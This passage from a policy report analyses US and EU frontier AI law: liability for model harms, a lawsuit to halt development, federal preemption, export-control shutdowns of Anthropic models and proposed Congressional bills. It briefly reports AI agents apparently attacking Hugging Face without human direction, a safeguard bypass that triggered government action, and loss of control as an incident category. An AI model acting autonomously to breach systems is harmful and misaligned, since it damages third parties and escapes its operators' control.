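The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, encourages detailed promises by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers for the same four dangers that OpenAI listed. OpenAI wrote one document to satisfy both the Code and California's SB 53, so California may be able to enforce a detailed promise that SB 53 did not require. A company could avoid this by writing a detailed framework for the EU and a vaguer one for California, but it would have to explain the difference if the public ever saw both.

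### Can victims sue in the United States?

Fines go to the state, not to the people a model has harmed. Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* points out that the Illinois Act offers no legal route to compensation for people who suffer injuries or financial losses from AI, and the Act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. SB 53 doesn't give victims this right either, although employees can sue over retaliation. But both laws preserve existing remedies, the most important of which is a negligence claim.

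To win a negligence case, a victim generally has to prove that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused actual harm. SB 53 may make it easier to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. If a company skipped a test it had promised in its published framework, the victim can argue that it fell below even its own standard of care. California courts can also presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. That presumption would help only if the violation caused the injury, and a late report or a missing risk tier would rarely cause one.

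Causation is hardest to prove when a criminal misuses a model. If someone used a model to make a nerve agent and killed 20 people, the company would blame the criminal, and a court would ask whether the company could have foreseen the crime. A developer that had published a framework about this danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The victims' families would still have to show that the model made a difference and that the attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere.

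PYMNTS reports that under New York's original bill, a developer would have been liable for harm caused by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. Developers would not have been liable for every misuse, but courts would have had to consider what they could have done differently.

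When a model acts without human direction, as in the Hugging Face attack, there is no criminal to blame. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Hugging Face might still struggle to recover its costs by suing for negligence, because American courts usually do not compensate financial losses without injury or property damage. The federal computer crime law also lets victims of hacking sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention would count if nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack.

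Supporters of liability argue that companies expecting to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to find the best safeguards and keep improving them, so legislators do not need to know which safeguards work. This argument holds for accidents of moderate size but not for the catastrophes these laws address, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a court awarded $5 million for each of 10,000 deaths, the total would be $50 billion, more than the annual revenue of the company in the table above. Liability can therefore support rules that prevent catastrophes but cannot replace them, and it would continue to vary by state unless Congress adopted a federal duty of care.

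### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, seeking to prevent harm rather than win compensation for it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

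The suit seeks a remedy that no state regulator can order under the new AI laws, but it faces two large obstacles. First, private groups can generally use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to fight the practice. Second, the companies can argue that the legislature considered the dangers of frontier models and chose to require disclosure, so a judge should not impose a ban. That argument seems likely to persuade a court, although the nonprofits can reply that SB 53 preserves existing remedies.

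Virkkunen has suggested that the company leaders' warnings may be marketing, but added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If a model later caused harm, a victim could use the warnings to show that the company knew of the danger.

### Compensation in Europe

The EU abandoned a law that would have made it easier to sue over AI. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove that a company was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who claim that a company was careless therefore still depend on the differing laws of 27 countries.

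The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes companies pay for harm from defective products even if the companies were not careless, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that seems likely. It can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

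The directive is more favourable to victims than American negligence law when a criminal contributes to the harm. It does not reduce a company's liability because someone else's act also played a part. If a defective safeguard let a terrorist get help with a weapon, the victims could claim full compensation from the developer, though they would still have to establish that the safeguard was defective.

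However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or loss of data that they do not use purely for work, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the July attack. Companies can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. Developers are likely to use this defence often, since even they cannot fully predict what a new model will do.

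### What makes a voluntary promise binding?

Consumer protection law can punish a company that lies about keeping a voluntary promise. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements that matter to customers, and the states have similar laws. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that makes the promise legally binding. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after breaking privacy promises. When the FTC later accused it of violating the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, more than 1,600 times the largest fine the new state AI laws allow for a single violation.

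If a company sells shares with a prospectus that contains a materially false statement about its safety practices, investors who buy them and lose money can also sue. This remedy matters more as AI companies go public. A customer or government can write a safety promise into a contract and sue if the company breaks it.

These laws can more easily punish a company for deceiving people than for changing its commitments. Anthropic announced and explained its decision to drop its promise to pause, so it would be difficult to claim that it had deceived anyone. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may also be neither customers nor investors, and so have no claim of their own.

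A company's promise becomes much stronger when the company makes it to a public authority in return for something it wants. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, so it gave them written commitments on safety. The EU can make a similar bargain under Article 93 of the AI Act. To end an investigation, a company may have to accept a binding version of a promise it could otherwise have rewritten.

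## Can US federal action replace or override the state laws?

Congress could replace the state laws but has not, and the president cannot do it alone. The leading House bill would override most of the state rules, but it would require more of developers than the states do. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to fight state AI laws, yet SB 53 still applies and the New York and Illinois laws are due to start in January. In June 2026 the administration turned to export controls, which the Commerce Department used to take two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market for almost three weeks.

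### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly by barring states from regulating a subject. Even without such a ban, a federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, for example because nobody could obey both. A federal deadline of 72 hours for developers to report an accident would not conflict with California's 15 days, since a company could meet both by reporting within 72 hours. But if Congress made the reports secret and a state required companies to publish them, federal law would override the state law.

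An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and does not displace state law by itself. An agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, has argued this at each stage of the dispute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also says the power lies with Congress, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

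### The December 2025 order

Trump's order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until one existed, a campaign against state laws. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave these instructions:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them.
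- Other agencies were to consider giving certain grants only to states that agreed not to pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

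The FCC's task is the most relevant to the frontier laws, which mostly impose reporting and disclosure duties. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, so its power over an AI company's safety plans is doubtful. The FTC's task is less relevant because SB 53 does not require companies to change their models' answers.

The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI did sue over Colorado's AI Act, a law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court ruled.

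The administration has had more success with political pressure. Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53 and would have covered the same developers. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Illinois still passed the strictest of the three frontier laws months after Trump's order.

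### Could a court strike the laws down anyway?

The order suggests two constitutional arguments that need no new federal statute. One is that state laws sometimes regulate activity outside the state and so interfere with interstate commerce. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California testing rule affects a product that people use in Texas.

States have a good answer to challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The clause forbids states to discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, but a law does not breach it merely by having effects in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and other developers alike, and most of its burden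 is paperwork.

The second argument concerns compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that catastrophic risk is just as contested, and that a state cannot make it publish its opinions about that risk.

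California could reply that courts give states more freedom to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product. A test result or the date of an accident fits that description well, but a company's judgement about which risks are acceptable fits less well, even though SB 53 lets the company reach whatever conclusion it honestly holds. The speech argument looks like the more serious of the two, but it is stronger against some duties than others, and a court could strike down one duty and leave the rest.

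### What SB 53 does if Washington acts

SB 53 contains a clause saying that the law does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Constitution would have the same effect without the clause, but including it shows that California's legislators expected federal rules and wanted the rest of the law to stay in force if part of it was preempted.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, even if that means reporting only to the federal government. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53. California could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on any company that chose to rely on it.

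The federal government has so far produced little that California could designate. Its 2026 arrangements concern access to models before release, and it has kept their terms secret.

### How Washington began to control releases

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Duque 2026, *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*). Under its voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. The order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licensing without a statute authorizing it.

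Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. Some of the employees who had built the models were foreign nationals. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced them to control access to an AI model. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the order led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale.

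About two weeks after the order, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), and the models returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) treats the two episodes as one change of strategy.

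An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress had reached the same view in August, calling the framework voluntary "in name only". The licensing label is fair because a licence is permission that a company needs before it acts, and after 12 June any developer had good reason to seek the government's permission, even though the framework was nominally voluntary.

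### A strong power without published rules

The federal government's power to stop a release is far greater than anything in the state laws. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue would lose about $156 million if its sales fell by even a tenth for 19 days, while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The shutdown also took effect immediately.

A company can read the state laws before it decides what to do, but the reasons for the June action are still in dispute, and other developers would draw a different lesson from each explanation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, and objected that the government had applied no formal test or agreed threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records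 two other possible explanations, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, or that the administration was pursuing an existing quarrel with Anthropic.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) questioned whether laws on transferring technology can apply to people who only use a model. A developer that wanted a court to settle this would have to sue the department whose approval it might need for its next release.

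The administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Some secrecy makes sense, since detailed results could show attackers what a model can do, and companies might train their models to pass a known test. The government could still publish general criteria without helping attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests using a compute threshold or capability assessment as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities and checks on later changes to the model.

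Federal review does not override the state laws, so a company that passes it must still publish the risk summary SB 53 requires. But the company may redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law. If the federal government does more of its testing in secret, companies could lawfully leave more out of their public reports.

### What Congress might do

Congress has been wary of simply removing state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a list of principles for legislation, one of which was that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). That principle would affect all three frontier laws, because they govern how developers test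 and manage their models.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive, but the bill would also stop states from enforcing such obligations. Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The three areas do not include whistleblower protection, so state whistleblower rules would probably stay.

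In return, the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than the states in several ways:

- **Incidents.** Loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would fit much better than it fits SB 53.
- **Safety frameworks.** The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, so companies could no longer write whatever they liked.
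- **Hacking.** A model that helps a person build a cyber weapon can pose a catastrophic risk, which would close a gap in the state definition.
- **Coverage.** A large developer is one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would catch many well-funded start-ups that the states' $500 million revenue test misses.
- **Outside checks.** Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit. For the very largest, licensed verifiers would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

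The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary a public procedure for stopping a model. If a model's development, release or internal use presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend it for up to 45 days, then issue a renewable 90-day order. The company could demand a hearing and go to court, and breaking an order could cost it $10 million a day. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for that reason in any other way. This would prevent a repeat of June's export-control action if the stated reason were imminent catastrophe, but an administration could try to give a different reason.

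The original bill's weakness is that it would depend on a single department. Officials could set weak minimum standards, and states could not compensate with stricter ones. The department could also raise the thresholds for coverage but could not lower them as training became more efficient.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws that are less strict, which would set a floor, whereas the original set a ceiling. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. In a September letter that ARI (2026) published, safety groups asked the Senate for a floor and for safety standards written by the government instead of the companies.

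In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the government might also gain power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and that states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks. Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof of reasonable precautions and sent in government auditors. The duty would revive much of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but nobody had settled what "reasonable" meant. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

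The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also from September, would go much further. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw AI that exceeds human intelligence and systems that show listed warning signs, and it would pause advanced AI development. State disclosure rules would still be useful for the models that remained legal.

| Proposal | Likely effect on the state frontier rules | Position in early December 2026 |
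|---|---|---|
| White House principles | Remove them | Request to Congress, March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Remove most and substitute duties that are stricter in several respects | In a House committee |
| Trahan's rewrite | Keep stricter state rules and raise the minimum elsewhere | Outline published; no full text |
| Senate duty of care | Remove some and add a federal standard of conduct | Talks stalled in September |
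| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, described in Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* | Keep them except where they conflict with the federal law | Draft, March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Add a ban above them | Introduced in September |

None of these is close to becoming law. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. But Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Lawmakers have not agreed on preemption either, the Associated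 Press reported on 4 December in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### A national standard or a patchwork?

Davis Wright Tremaine claims that a national standard already exists in practice, and this is largely right for now. The three state laws are mostly alike, and where they differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. For example, doing an audit to comply with Illinois law doesn't break any rule elsewhere. The extra work falls mainly on large developers.

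The industry's figures for the cost of a patchwork of state AI laws are weak evidence about frontier safety laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but most of those bills have nothing to do with frontier safety. CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of state laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the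 data they need to do it. That conflict is real, but it comes from online safety laws.

The complaint about differing state laws could become more convincing. New York's new office can write its own regulations, and California may change its definitions. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed bill, plans to bring it back. The first version used the same thresholds as California but added child-protection plans for large chatbots. Each addition may be sensible, but the laws of ten states, each with its own additions, would be harder to follow than those of three. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes the three-year freeze on state laws proposed in an earlier House draft because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

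As the industry points out, a federal minimum standard would not end the differences between state laws. Congress could reduce the burden by copying SB 53's approach to incident reports and letting one federal filing satisfy every state whose requirements it meets. States could still require more where they had a reason to, and companies would not have to file repeated reports on the same incident.

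The companies have become more willing to accept regulation but have not agreed on who should regulate them. OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law, and Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. The voluntary accord that both signed with Google, Meta and xAI in September did not rule out future regulation, but Associated Press found it unclear how much oversight the industry would accept. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a consistent national approach. Trahan's national minimum will test that position because it leaves states free to require more.
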